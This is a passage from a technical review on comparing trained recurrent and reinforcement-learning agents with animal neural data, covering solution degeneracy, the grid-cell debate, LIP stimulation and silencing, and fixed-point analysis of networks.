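They applied this to 15 agents trained by reinforcement learning to find the source of a simulated odour. The five best agents succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, and the five worst never did. The best agents responded to input significantly more alike than the worst agents did, while the two groups' own dynamics did not differ significantly. Agents that never find the source probably also smell less of the odour, so their response to it is harder to estimate.

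The researchers also reanalyzed Luo and colleagues' recordings of rats that counted clicks. Input had less control over neural activity after the estimated moment of commitment, with a median drop of 48%. This agrees with what Luo and colleagues had found by another method. Because both results come from the same recordings, their agreement supports the new method more than it strengthens the original finding.

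Unrecorded neurons are another source of error. A click can excite neurons that the electrodes miss, and these can excite the recorded neurons a moment later. A simple fit then fails to separate the effect of the click from the recorded neurons' own dynamics. Huang and colleagues simulated systems with 20 variables, observed only two of them, and measured how well the scores sorted the systems into the correct groups, where 1 is the best possible result. In a sample run, the simple fit achieved 0.68 for the systems' own dynamics and 0.19 for their responses to input. A method that first estimates the hidden variables from past activity and input raised these to 0.94 and 0.83.

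Unrecorded neurons can make one mechanism look like another. Imagine ten neurons in a chain, where each is active for one step and then activates the next, and an eleventh neuron that responds equally to all ten. The eleventh neuron has no memory, but after a single pulse of input it fires at a constant level for ten steps. Someone who recorded only this neuron during those steps would fit the rule $s_t = s_{t-1}$ and wrongly conclude that it sustains its own activity, like a perfect accumulator. If an experimenter raised its activity by 0.5, the increase would be gone one step later, but under the fitted rule it would last.

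More trials would not correct this error, because every trial shows the same constant level. Recording the chain would correct it, and researchers can always do that in an agent. They can also use an agent to measure how serious the problem is for a given task, by fitting the dynamics to 20 of its 128 units and comparing the result with the equations that the whole network follows. If the fit to 20 units gives the wrong mechanism, a similar fit to a few hundred neurons from a monkey is a poor benchmark for the agent, however high the similarity score.

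## One task, many trained solutions

A high similarity score doesn't show why an agent resembles an animal. The task may have only one workable solution, or the researcher may have chosen settings that happen to produce the resemblance. Networks can often solve the same task equally well with different internal mechanisms, which researchers call solution degeneracy. The more mechanisms that can solve a task, the less likely an agent is to have learned the one the animal uses.

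### The argument from convergence

People who take a match as a sign of a shared mechanism usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The task has few good solutions.
2. Training finds one of them.
3. Evolution and learning have given the animal one of them too.
4. The agent and the animal therefore probably share a solution, and similar activity confirms it.

Neural recordings add less when a task has fewer solutions. If a task had exactly one good solution, every agent that did the task well would have it, and neural data would not be needed to show this. When there are several solutions, a match between agent and animal is informative only if the matching feature varies between them. For example, if there were ten equally likely solutions, an agent would have a 10% chance of sharing the animal's. Finding a feature in the agent that occurs in all ten would leave that chance at 10%, but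 finding one that occurs only in the animal's solution and one other would raise it to 50%.

### What a hard task can force networks to share

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that harder tasks have fewer solutions, a claim they call the contravariance principle. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi proved versions of it for layered networks. They want to explain why networks that do better at vision or hearing tasks also tend to predict neural activity better, and why successive layers tend to match successive brain areas.

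One of their theorems concerns single units in two networks, where each layer of one network is a linear function of the corresponding layer of the other. A unit in one network could still be a mixture of several units in the other, but the nonlinear function limits such mixing. For example, suppose two units in network A receive the inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, two units in network B receive $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, and both networks set negative values to zero. For the inputs $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -2)$, A's output is $(1, 0)$ both times, while B's is $(0, 2)$ and then $(0, 3)$, so no linear function can turn A's outputs into B's. If the next layers are also linearly related and use the units' outputs, the units must match one to one, apart from their scale.

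The guarantee depends on how many units the task requires:

$$\text{share of matching units} \;\geq\; \frac{m}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of units in the layer, and $m$ is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a network of that design must use to do the task. If a task needs at least 32 units and the layer has 128, the theorem guarantees a match for only a quarter of the layer's units. A second theorem shows that if the final layers of two networks are linearly related and neither network has redundant units, their earlier layers almost always match too.

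This is the strongest argument for convergence because it derives the similarity between units from the difficulty of the task. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody has established whether brains and trained networks are free of redundant units, or whether learning avoids the rare exceptions to the theorem. The guarantee also seems weak for many agents that researchers compare with animals, because choosing between left and right may need only a few of an agent's 128 recurrent units. A recurrent network also uses the same weights at every time step, so a result that holds for almost all layered networks doesn't automatically hold for recurrent ones.

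### What recurrent networks of different types share

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested directly whether recurrent networks trained on the same task converge on similar solutions. They combined four types of recurrent layer, including the LSTM, with two nonlinear functions, three sizes and four penalties on large weights. They trained 30 networks with each of the 96 combinations, or 2,880 networks per task, all by supervised learning. The tasks were to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels, to produce a sine wave of a given frequency, and to add up one of two noisy streams of evidence, depending on a cue.

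The geometry of the networks' activity depended heavily on the type of layer and the nonlinear function. A trained network could be more similar to an untrained network of its own type than to a trained network of another type. A geometric match between an agent and a brain may therefore result more from the researcher's choice of recurrent layer than from what the agent learned.

The networks' fixed points, the states that stay the same while the input is constant, were much more alike. In the pulse-memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered pulses, and unstable ones between them. The researchers started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it went. The resulting transition maps were very similar across all network types.

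This is good evidence that some features of the dynamics come mainly from the task. If very different artificial networks share them, a brain that does the same task may well have them too. However, Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out the networks with an unusual number of fixed points before comparing the maps. These were less than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to have found a different solution.

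### How much trained networks vary

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes other tasks on which networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. The solutions fell into a handful of types, but a network's activity in response to the trained stimuli only partly predicted its type. Researchers who record an agent only during its usual task may therefore be unable to tell which solution it has learned.

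Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured what makes solutions more or less varied. They used supervised learning to train 3,400 plain recurrent networks on four tasks, usually 50 for each setting. They used dynamical similarity analysis to compare the networks' dynamics, and compared their weights after allowing for the arbitrary order of the units. They compared behaviour by measuring how much the networks' errors differed when a trial or its delay lasted twice as long as in training.

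| As this increases | Dynamics become | Weights become | Behaviour becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the task | less varied | more varied | less varied |
| How far training reshapes the network's features | less varied | more varied | more varied |
| Number of units | less varied | less varied | less varied |
| Penalties that simplify the connections | less varied | less varied | less varied |

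The first row supports the contravariance principle for dynamics. For example, when networks had to compare two pulses, a longer delay between the pulses made the networks' dynamics more alike. The same reasoning implies that solutions should differ most on simple laboratory tasks. The result depends on dynamical similarity analysis, which can assign different scores to systems with the same dynamics. The four factors had different effects when the researchers compared the geometry of the activity instead.

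Even within one set, networks can share some features and differ in others. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms on command. In all 20, the slowest rhythm had its own group of units, but how much the three faster rhythms shared units varied between networks. The networks switched rhythm by changing which units oscillated, the units' average activity or their relative timing. The mechanism for a given pair of rhythms depended on the training run, so someone who had trained only one network could easily have mistaken its mechanism for the general one.

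### Solutions that ordinary training doesn't find

*Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) shows why a solution isn't necessarily the only one, even if 40 networks all learn it. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks to add up one of two noisy streams, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. Every network stored the sum as a position along a line of nearly fixed points, with a separate line for each stream.

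They then trained another network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda S$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task, $S$ measures how well the new network's activity predicts that of a standard network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising prediction in the other direction would not have worked, because the new network could have kept the standard solution and added a lot of unrelated activity. The researchers also excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, because any network that solves the task must have it.

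The penalised networks kept the information they needed in oscillating patterns of activity instead of in a line of fixed points. In the pulse-memory task, one of these networks held the eight combinations without a stable fixed point for any of them, so the task does not strictly require the eight stable states that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found.

Defenders of convergence can reply that these solutions are not equally good. The standard networks usually did better under their training conditions, and the penalised networks made small but noticeable errors in the pulse-memory task. But the ranking sometimes reversed under harder conditions. When networks had to remember an angle for a long time with a lot of noise, one penalised network clearly beat the standard ones, although it did worse when the memory demand was low. The best solution therefore depends on the conditions an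 animal faces.

The solution a network learns also depends on what training penalizes. Suppose a network must store a value of 1 for ten time steps. It can use one unit that feeds back onto itself with a weight of 1, which keeps the unit's activity at 1 throughout. It can also use a chain of ten units, with activity that starts at 1/512 and doubles at each connection until it reaches 1 at the tenth step. The sum of squared activity is 10 for the single unit and about 1.33 for the chain, so a penalty on activity favors the chain. The sum of squared recurrent weights is 1 for the single unit and 36 for the chain, so a penalty on weights favors the single unit. The chain also amplifies errors, so an error of 0.01 in its first unit grows to 5.12 in its last.

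Qian and Pehlevan (2026) analyse this tradeoff mathematically in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*. Training by gradient descent favours small weights and therefore persistent activity. A strong penalty on activity favours long chains that amplify a faint signal, but the need to withstand noise limits this effect. Their model best reproduced activity patterns in a premotor area during a memory task when it combined resistance to noise with a moderate penalty on activity. If brains have to save energy in this way, an animal and a network can both solve the same task well but in different ways.

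### Training by reward

The recurrent-network studies described so far in this section used supervised training or a comparable direct error signal, so their findings may not apply to agents. Kononov and colleagues found that reward-trained networks often kept oscillating where supervised ones settled at a fixed point. Widening the range of starting weights made oscillations much more common in the reward-trained networks but had almost no effect on the supervised ones. The reward-trained networks also had similar numbers of units for positive and negative evidence, while the supervised networks usually had unequal numbers.

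Kononov and colleagues conclude that learning by reward leads networks to develop richer dynamics. It may instead preserve more of the dynamics they started with, since networks with large random weights can oscillate before any training. Counting oscillations in the untrained networks would help distinguish these explanations. The supervised networks also had a target output at every time step, which may have constrained their activity more than a reward did. The researchers stopped training each network at 95% accuracy, so a large difference in performance can't explain the result, but they have not tested whether the oscillations help a network choose.

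Reward-trained agents also differ from one another. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two non-recurrent agents to find the goal in a maze that other researchers had used with mice. One agent used DQN, which learns the value of each action, and the other used proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The networks were identical except for their output layers, and both agents solved the maze.

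In the DQN agent, activity was similar at positions that the maze's symmetry makes equivalent, such as matching points in two mirror-image branches. In the other agent, it was similar at positions where the best action was the same. Only 5% of the pairs of positions with the same best action are also equivalent by symmetry. A third algorithm, which learns values like DQN but collects its experience like proximal policy optimisation, gave the same pattern as DQN, so what an agent learns to estimate seems to matter more than how it gathers data. Although the first two agents both solve the maze, how well each matches mouse neurons could depend on the algorithm used to train it.

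### Four hundred agents and a balloon

Training many agents lets researchers compare each type of solution with neural data. *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices* (Price, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained 400 recurrent agents with different random starting weights. The agents inflated simulated balloons, which were worth more the larger they got but nothing if they popped. The 50 balloons in each series had similar maximum sizes, which the agent had to discover.

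The researchers sorted the agents' units into 12 kinds by their activity, then sorted the agents into three types by their mix of units. The 227 agents of the largest type, called Bimodal, tended to treat a series of balloons as either small or large. The 60 agents of the smallest type, called Explorers, found the right size slowly over the 50 balloons. The Bimodal agents scored more points than the Explorers without popping significantly more balloons. The other 113 agents looked like a mixture of the two types, and the researchers did not analyse them further.

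The sorting method always returns as many groups as the user requests, so the three types may be parts of a continuum. But the researchers sorted the agents by internal activity alone, and the types also differed in behaviour, which suggests the distinction is real.

For comparison, 44 people with epilepsy did a similar task while electrodes recorded from their brains. The researchers sorted the 47 sessions by behaviour into 38 Bimodal and 9 Explorer sessions, then pooled the neurons within each group (473 Bimodal and 124 Explorer). In the Bimodal group, the neurons' average activity followed a separate arc for each expected balloon size, and the arcs were ordered by that size, as in the Bimodal agents. The Explorer group's neurons showed no such structure and did not resemble the Explorer agents.

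The agents thus predicted the behaviour of both groups but the neural activity of only the Bimodal group. The failure in the Explorer group could be due to noise, since that group had about a quarter as many neurons. The researchers tried to rule this out by measuring how far the geometry of smaller samples of Bimodal neurons was from that of the Explorer group. Checking whether 124 randomly chosen Bimodal neurons still produce ordered arcs would be a more direct test.

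One of the reported similarities is also doubtful. The researchers measured the angle between the direction that encodes balloon size and the direction in which activity varies most. It averaged 28° in Bimodal agents and 69° in Explorer agents. The corresponding angles in people were 114° and 65°, which the researchers call analogous. But the sign of the direction of greatest variance is arbitrary, so 114° is equivalent to 66°. By this measure the two groups of people hardly differ, and both are closer to the Explorer agents.

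The tasks differed too. People could tell a balloon's likely size from its colour, while the agents had to work it out from previous balloons. A slow start may therefore have had different causes in people and in agents.

### Animals also differ from each other

Pagan and colleagues (2025) found that individual rats can solve one task in different ways. They also trained many recurrent networks on a context-dependent decision task. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) report that these networks covered only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with the neural data. Ordinary training may therefore produce less varied solutions than a group of animals does.

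Pooling data from several animals can create a benchmark that fits none of them. Suppose three rats accumulate evidence perfectly and three others lose 20% of it at each step. After five steps, the first three retain all of the initial evidence and the others retain 33%, so the average is 66%. An agent that loses 8% per step would match this average almost exactly, although no rat loses 8%. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each agent with each animal separately. They can then check whether an agent is as similar to the animals as the animals are to one another, the standard Yamins and Nayebi describe for models of the brain in general.

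### The dispute over grid cells

The best-known argument about convergence concerns grid cells, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained an LSTM network to track its position in a square room from its own movements, a task called path integration. It learned by supervision to predict the activity of simulated place cells, each active around one spot, and some of its units developed hexagonal patterns. Nobody had built these patterns in, and much evidence links grid cells to path integration, so the result looked like a clear case of convergence.

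Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, trained a similar network with a high or low learning rate and with strict or loose limits on the size of each update. Hexagonal patterns appeared only with a low learning rate and strict limits, while the other settings produced square ones. When the simulated place cells covered only part of the room, the network's error became very low even though its units showed no clear grid, showing that a network can learn to track its position without hexagonal units. Grid-like patterns also appeared in a network without recurrence that inferred its position from images, so they can arise without path integration.

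In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete objected that grid-like units came from particular design choices and not from the task. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied, and Schaeffer and colleagues answered with two more papers. Dorrell and Whittington review the exchange in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2026). They don't consider the need for finely tuned settings a fatal objection, because the brain could use those settings. That is possible, but the argument from convergence would then be weaker, since the task alone would no longer explain the hexagonal patterns.

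They take the objection to the simulated place cells more seriously. In many of these models, each place cell's activity was a difference of Gaussians, a peak surrounded by a ring of suppression. Real place cells fit a plain Gaussian bump better. The choice matters because it favours a particular spacing. If the two Gaussians have widths $\sigma_1 < \sigma_2$ and equal volume, the strength of a pattern with spatial frequency $k$ in their difference is

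$$e^{-\sigma_1^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2 k^2/2}$$

This is zero at $k = 0$ and largest when

$$k^2 = \frac{2\ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)}{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2}$$

If each place cell's activity is modelled as the difference of two Gaussians with widths of 10 and 20 centimetres, the strongest pattern repeats every 65 centimetres. Halving the widths reduces this spacing to 33 centimetres. A network trained to reproduce these place cells will represent the spacing strongly, and requiring its activity to be non-negative then favours hexagonal patterns over square ones. A plain Gaussian has no preferred spacing, and many realistic place cells produce no grid cells in these models. Much of the grid pattern that seemed to emerge by itself therefore came from the designers' choice of target.

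A hexagonal pattern is also only one property of grid cells. In animals, grid cells form modules, groups of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. This makes path integration simple, because a step north always moves activity from one cell to the same other cell, wherever the animal is. Models that only encode position efficiently, without path integration, can produce hexagons but not this arrangement. In some of them, the lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30° from each other, which nobody has observed in animals.

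Dorrell and Whittington conclude that most of the data can be explained by combining path integration, a precise, nonlinearly decodable code for position, and biological limits such as the energy that neural activity requires. Models with these features produce several modules with aligned lattices, although cells that respond to both position and heading are still hard to explain. This is a weaker form of convergence, in which similar tasks lead to similar solutions when the networks also face similar constraints. The modules are better evidence for this than the hexagons, because models with quite different aims could all produce hexagons.

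### Choosing and reporting agents

Researchers need to train enough agents to see the less common solutions. If a share $p$ of training runs leads to an alternative solution, the chance that none of $n$ runs produces it is $(1-p)^n$. Explorers made up 15% of the balloon agents. At that rate, the chance of finding no Explorers is about 20% with ten agents and 4% with twenty. The dot-motion study used ten agents of each main type.

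More random seeds do not help if the training procedure strongly favours one solution, as it did for the 40 networks with identical solutions. Researchers should also vary the type of recurrent layer, the scale of the starting weights and the learning algorithm. They should include at least one algorithm that learns values and one that adjusts action probabilities directly. It is also useful to penalise similarity to the usual solution. If agents still find the same mechanism, the case for convergence is much stronger.

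Researchers should also fix these choices, and the features they will compare, before looking at the neural data, because trying many settings or features makes a chance match more likely. Selecting agents by their reward or behaviour is less risky than selecting them by their resemblance to neurons, as long as researchers then compare all the selected agents with the recordings.

Finally, researchers should report how many agents solved the task with the signature and how many solved it without. If any solved it without, the task does not require the signature. Agents that have the signature but use a different mechanism are just as important, although identifying them takes evidence other than the signature.

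## Tests that intervene on the network or the brain

Activity can correlate closely with a decision without influencing it. To test whether ramping activity helps produce a choice, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the choice changes. In a brain, they can stimulate neurons with a weak current or silence them with a drug. In an agent, they can set any unit to any value without changing the trained weights, whereas retraining the agent without recurrence changes those weights.

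### Stimulating MT and LIP

In the early 1990s, Daniel Salzman and colleagues stimulated small groups of motion-sensitive neurons while monkeys judged moving dots. The monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often, as if the dots had contained more motion in that direction. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, did a similar experiment in LIP. They stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys on a random half of trials, from the start of the motion until the eye movement. One of the two eye-movement targets lay in the response field of the stimulated neurons.

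The monkeys chose that target slightly more often, as if the dots had contained 2.1% more coherent motion towards it for one monkey and 1.0% more for the other. They also chose it faster, and chose the other target more slowly. The current probably affected the decision itself, because it never triggered an eye movement and didn't change the timing of eye movements that required no decision.

LIP stimulation affected response times more than choices, whereas MT stimulation affected both about equally. Hanks and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to one monkey's data to explain this difference. In the model, MT stimulation acted like extra momentary evidence equivalent to 9.3% coherence, and LIP stimulation acted like a shift in the decision variable's starting point, 16.9% of the way to one bound.

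Response times can distinguish this head start from extra drift, as a calculation with the same model shows. If the dots have no net motion, the head start raises the chance of reaching the nearer bound from 50% to 58%. Decisions that end at that bound become 12% faster, and decisions that end at the other become 10% slower. Extra drift that produced the same 58% would make both kinds of decision only about 1% faster.

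### Silencing MT and LIP

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from areas MT and LIP and then silenced them with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons near the injection. Before the injections, they measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was identical. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

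Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by only 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant, and did not shift the monkeys' choices towards either side. The drug did take effect in LIP: electrodes confirmed that the neurons were silent, and when the monkeys were free to look at either of two targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices better than MT activity did, yet LIP seemed to matter less for those choices. Someone who ranks an agent's units by how well they predict its answer could similarly misjudge which units the answer depends on.

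Other brain areas may have compensated for the silenced LIP. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. They also placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represents, to reduce any help from the other hemisphere, and performance still did not clearly change. They note that a stimulating current can spread to connected areas, so the earlier stimulation effects may not have come from LIP alone.

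Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. All four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. Averaging over a long session, or over many sessions, could easily hide such an effect.

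The result makes it plausible that LIP normally contributes to decisions without being indispensable, but it doesn't show that LIP adds up evidence. Silencing mainly caused a bias towards one side, with inconsistent effects on sensitivity. The bias was larger in a task where the monkeys judged which of two targets had appeared first, which gave them little evidence to accumulate. Neglect of one side of space could cause a similar bias. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that silencing LIP in one hemisphere should cause a bias, because the intact LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both answers. They don't know which neurons compensate.

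Compensation also occurs in MT, and it can be very fast. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that silencing neurons with light affected choices, but that the effects faded within a session. Behaviour was largely normal when the motion and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* found that, in mice comparing numbers of towers, silencing different cortical areas disrupted the use of evidence over different periods. Several areas may therefore share in accumulating evidence.

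Comparing an agent with LIP cannot yet show that the agent's ramping units play the same causal role as LIP neurons, because experiments on monkeys have not settled what that role is.

### Pushing an agent's state

Interventions are easier to interpret in an agent than in a brain. An agent with frozen weights can't relearn the task after researchers silence some of its units. Researchers can also repeat a trial exactly, or repeat it with only one sample of evidence changed.

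Suppose that a researcher adds 1 to a unit's activity at one time step, then lets the agent run for ten more steps with the same observations. The unit might follow any of these rules:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + x_t \qquad\qquad l_t = 0.9\,l_{t-1} + x_t \qquad\qquad c_t = s_t$$

The first is a perfect accumulator, and the second leaks 10% per step. The third has no memory and copies the perfect accumulator's sum from upstream. Over a short trial all three ramp, more steeply when the evidence is stronger, but they react differently to the push:

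| Unit | Difference ten steps after adding 1 to the unit | Difference ten steps after adding 1 to a sample of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect accumulator | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky accumulator | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Copy of the perfect accumulator | 0 | 1 |

Perturbing a unit's activity directly can show whether it accumulates evidence or only copies an upstream accumulator. Changing a sample of evidence can't distinguish the two, because the upstream accumulator stores the change and the copying unit reproduces it.

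Stimulating LIP resembles this test, except that the current stayed on until the monkey responded, so it acted like a small push at every step. In a perfect accumulator, pushes of 0.1 would add up to 1 after ten steps and 2 after twenty, as extra motion would. In a copy, the effect would stay at 0.1, and in the leaky accumulator it would level off at 1. The steady head start that Hanks and colleagues inferred therefore fits better if the stimulated tissue holds a copy or a leaky accumulator than if it holds a perfect one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the brain may not treat artificial spikes like natural input.

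The test can mislead in agents too. An LSTM keeps its memory mainly in the cell state $c_t$, so a push to the hidden state $h_t$ may vanish even if the unit accumulates evidence perfectly. A push can also affect later activity through the environment. In the timing agents without recurrence, for example, it could change where they looked and hence what they saw next. Replaying the original observations prevents this. The push should also be small enough to keep the unit within its normal range. Silencing a unit can also take it outside that range, since its activity may never be zero during the task. Replacing its activity with that from another trial is less disruptive.

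Even a push that lasts may not change the choice, for example if only the critic uses the unit, so researchers also have to measure the agent's answers. Suppose an agent adds up evidence and answers when the sum reaches 3 or −3. On trials without net motion, a push of 1 towards "right" at the start should raise the share of "right" answers from 50% to about 67%. If the share stays at 50%, the agent doesn't use that sum to choose. Pushes of the same size in random directions are a good control. In a layer of 128 units, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by only about 9%, so these pushes should usually have much less effect.

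### Fixed points and line attractors

An agent may spread its running sum over many units, in which case pushing them one at a time is slow and can miss the pattern. Fixed-point analysis examines all directions at once. It starts from the network's fixed points. With the network's rule written as $F$ and a constant input $u$, each one satisfies

$$h^* = F(h^*, u)$$

Researchers usually find such states by numerical search. Near one of them, a small deviation $d$ approximately follows

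$$d_{t+1} = J\,d_t$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the derivative of each unit's next activity with respect to each unit's present activity. An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction in which a push changes only in size, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it changes at each step. With an eigenvalue of 1 the push lasts, and with 0.9 it shrinks to 0.35 after ten steps. A network that accumulates evidence perfectly needs a fixed point for every possible sum. If these points form a line, and pushes away from the line die out, the line is called a line attractor.

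Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) made the best-known use of this method in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys watched coloured moving dots and judged either their direction or their colour, depending on a cue. The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field and pooled 388 single neurons with 1,014 recordings of several neurons at once. As the monkey accumulated the relevant evidence, the population's activity moved gradually along a choice axis. Momentary evidence about motion and colour pushed the activity along other axes.

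The irrelevant feature affected prefrontal activity almost as strongly as the relevant one. This was surprising because many neuroscientists thought the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the neurons that accumulate evidence. Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task by supervised learning and analysed its fixed points to find out how a circuit could receive both features but add up only one.

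The fixed points formed one line attractor when the cue indicated motion and another when it indicated colour. The researchers then ran a version of the push test, in which they started the network at a fixed point, gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour, and watched the activity settle. Both pulses at first moved the state along the line. This movement then grew if the pulsed feature was relevant and reversed if it was irrelevant.

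Two numbers are enough to reproduce this. Let $a$ be the accumulated evidence and $b$ a temporary signal. A motion pulse adds $(1, 1)$ to the state $(a, b)$, and a colour pulse adds $(1, -1)$. The cue selects one of two matrices:

$$J_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad J_{\text{colour}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the cue is for motion, the motion pulse becomes $(2, 0)$ after one step and stays there, while the colour pulse becomes $(0, 0)$. When the cue is for colour, the reverse happens. The top row of the matrix determines how much of a pulse the network keeps, and Mante and colleagues call the corresponding direction in their network the selection vector. Immediately after the pulse, $a$ is 1 in all four cases, so $a$ alone cannot be used to tell which pulses the network will discard.

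The network's activity reproduced the main features of the recordings, except that the monkeys' signals for momentary motion and colour faded before the dots disappeared, while the network's lasted. One monkey's colour signal also didn't clearly fit the proposed mechanism.

The study provides strong evidence about the network, because the researchers derived its mechanism from its equations and checked it with pulses. It remains a hypothesis that the monkeys' brains use the same mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of linear model to prefrontal recordings. Context changed the recurrent dynamics in one model and slightly changed the inputs in the other, and both performed equally well. So even when researchers fully understand a network's mechanism, the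 recordings it matches may also be compatible with a different one.

Mante and colleagues also trained a network on strong stimuli without internal noise. It developed an unstable point instead of the line attractor, so its activity soon moved to one of two final states, regardless of the strength of the sensory evidence. It still selected the relevant feature in the same way. Selection and accumulation can therefore occur separately, so finding one in an agent is not evidence for the other.

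The fixed points a network has without input sometimes reveal little about how it behaves with input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 50 to 200 units to imitate a process that jumps at random between a few hidden states. Without input, the networks' activity always settled at a single fixed point. With the noisy input they had received in training, it circulated along closed orbits, pausing in some regions and moving quickly through others. An agent that always receives input while deciding may likewise behave quite differently when a researcher sets that input to zero.

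### Analysing agents without neural recordings

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, also looked for structure in agents, but without comparing them with a brain. The agents solved mazes and played simple video games. The researchers trained some with proximal policy optimisation and others with evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights. Each agent faced the same maze or level several times in a row and kept its hidden state between attempts, so it could remember the route.

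After a few attempts, the agents repeated the same behaviour and their hidden states traced a closed loop. The researchers then made a small change to the state of the agent and its environment, and measured the distance $\delta$ between the changed run and the original. The average rate at which this distance grows over $K$ steps is approximately

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_t}$$

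For the accumulators in the push test, $\lambda$ would be 0 without a leak and −0.105 with a leak of 10%. $\lambda$ was mostly negative in the trained agents, so their activity returned to the loop after a disturbance. It was positive in networks with random weights.

The loops themselves are weak evidence of what the agents compute. Every new attempt starts from the same place and produces similar observations, and any network in which small disturbances fade tends to settle into a loop when its input repeats. Li and colleagues reply that only trained networks had loops that generated the actions needed to keep the observations repeating. This shows that such loops depend on training, but not what information they contain.

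Their intervention is more informative. They identified the directions in hidden-state space that correlated most strongly with the agent's route. They then set an agent's hidden state along those directions to the values it has once the agent knows the maze, and randomised the rest of the state. The agent skipped its usual exploration and went straight to the goal, and the most common time to settle on a good route fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When they randomised the state only along those directions and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared. The agents therefore store the route along these directions and use it to choose their actions, a conclusion that needed no neural data.

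Decoding without an intervention supports a weaker claim. The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* had 512 recurrent units and foraged in large arenas with food, water and predators. They explored new arenas in widening loops, then returned to food patches by direct routes. To test for memory and planning, the researchers trained a regression to predict the agents' past and future positions from the hidden state. But an agent that is walking north will probably be further north ten steps later, so its position and heading can predict its future position even if it has no plan. A stronger test would be to alter the hidden state so that the regression decodes a different destination, and see whether the agent goes there.

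### Same function, different hidden activity

The comparison with brains assumes that networks with similar hidden activity do similar things. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that the two can vary independently in a simple kind of network. It has an input $x$, a hidden layer $h = W_1 x$ and an output $y = W_2 W_1 x$, with no nonlinear function and no recurrence. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the weights can change to

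$$W_1 \to Q W_1 \qquad\qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

The output stays exactly the same because $Q^{-1}$ cancels $Q$, but the hidden activity changes from $h$ to $Qh$.

Suppose the network copies two numbers, and three stimuli have the hidden states $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The third is 1 away from each of the others. If $Q$ multiplies the second number by 10, the third stimulus is still 1 away from the second but 10 away from the first. Representational similarity analysis would show a large change, although the network's output would be the same. In a task with a hierarchy of items, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing the output.

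It is also easy to change an agent's answers without changing the evidence its hidden state encodes. For example, swapping the actor's weights for "left" and "right" reverses the answers of an agent that judges which way dots are moving.

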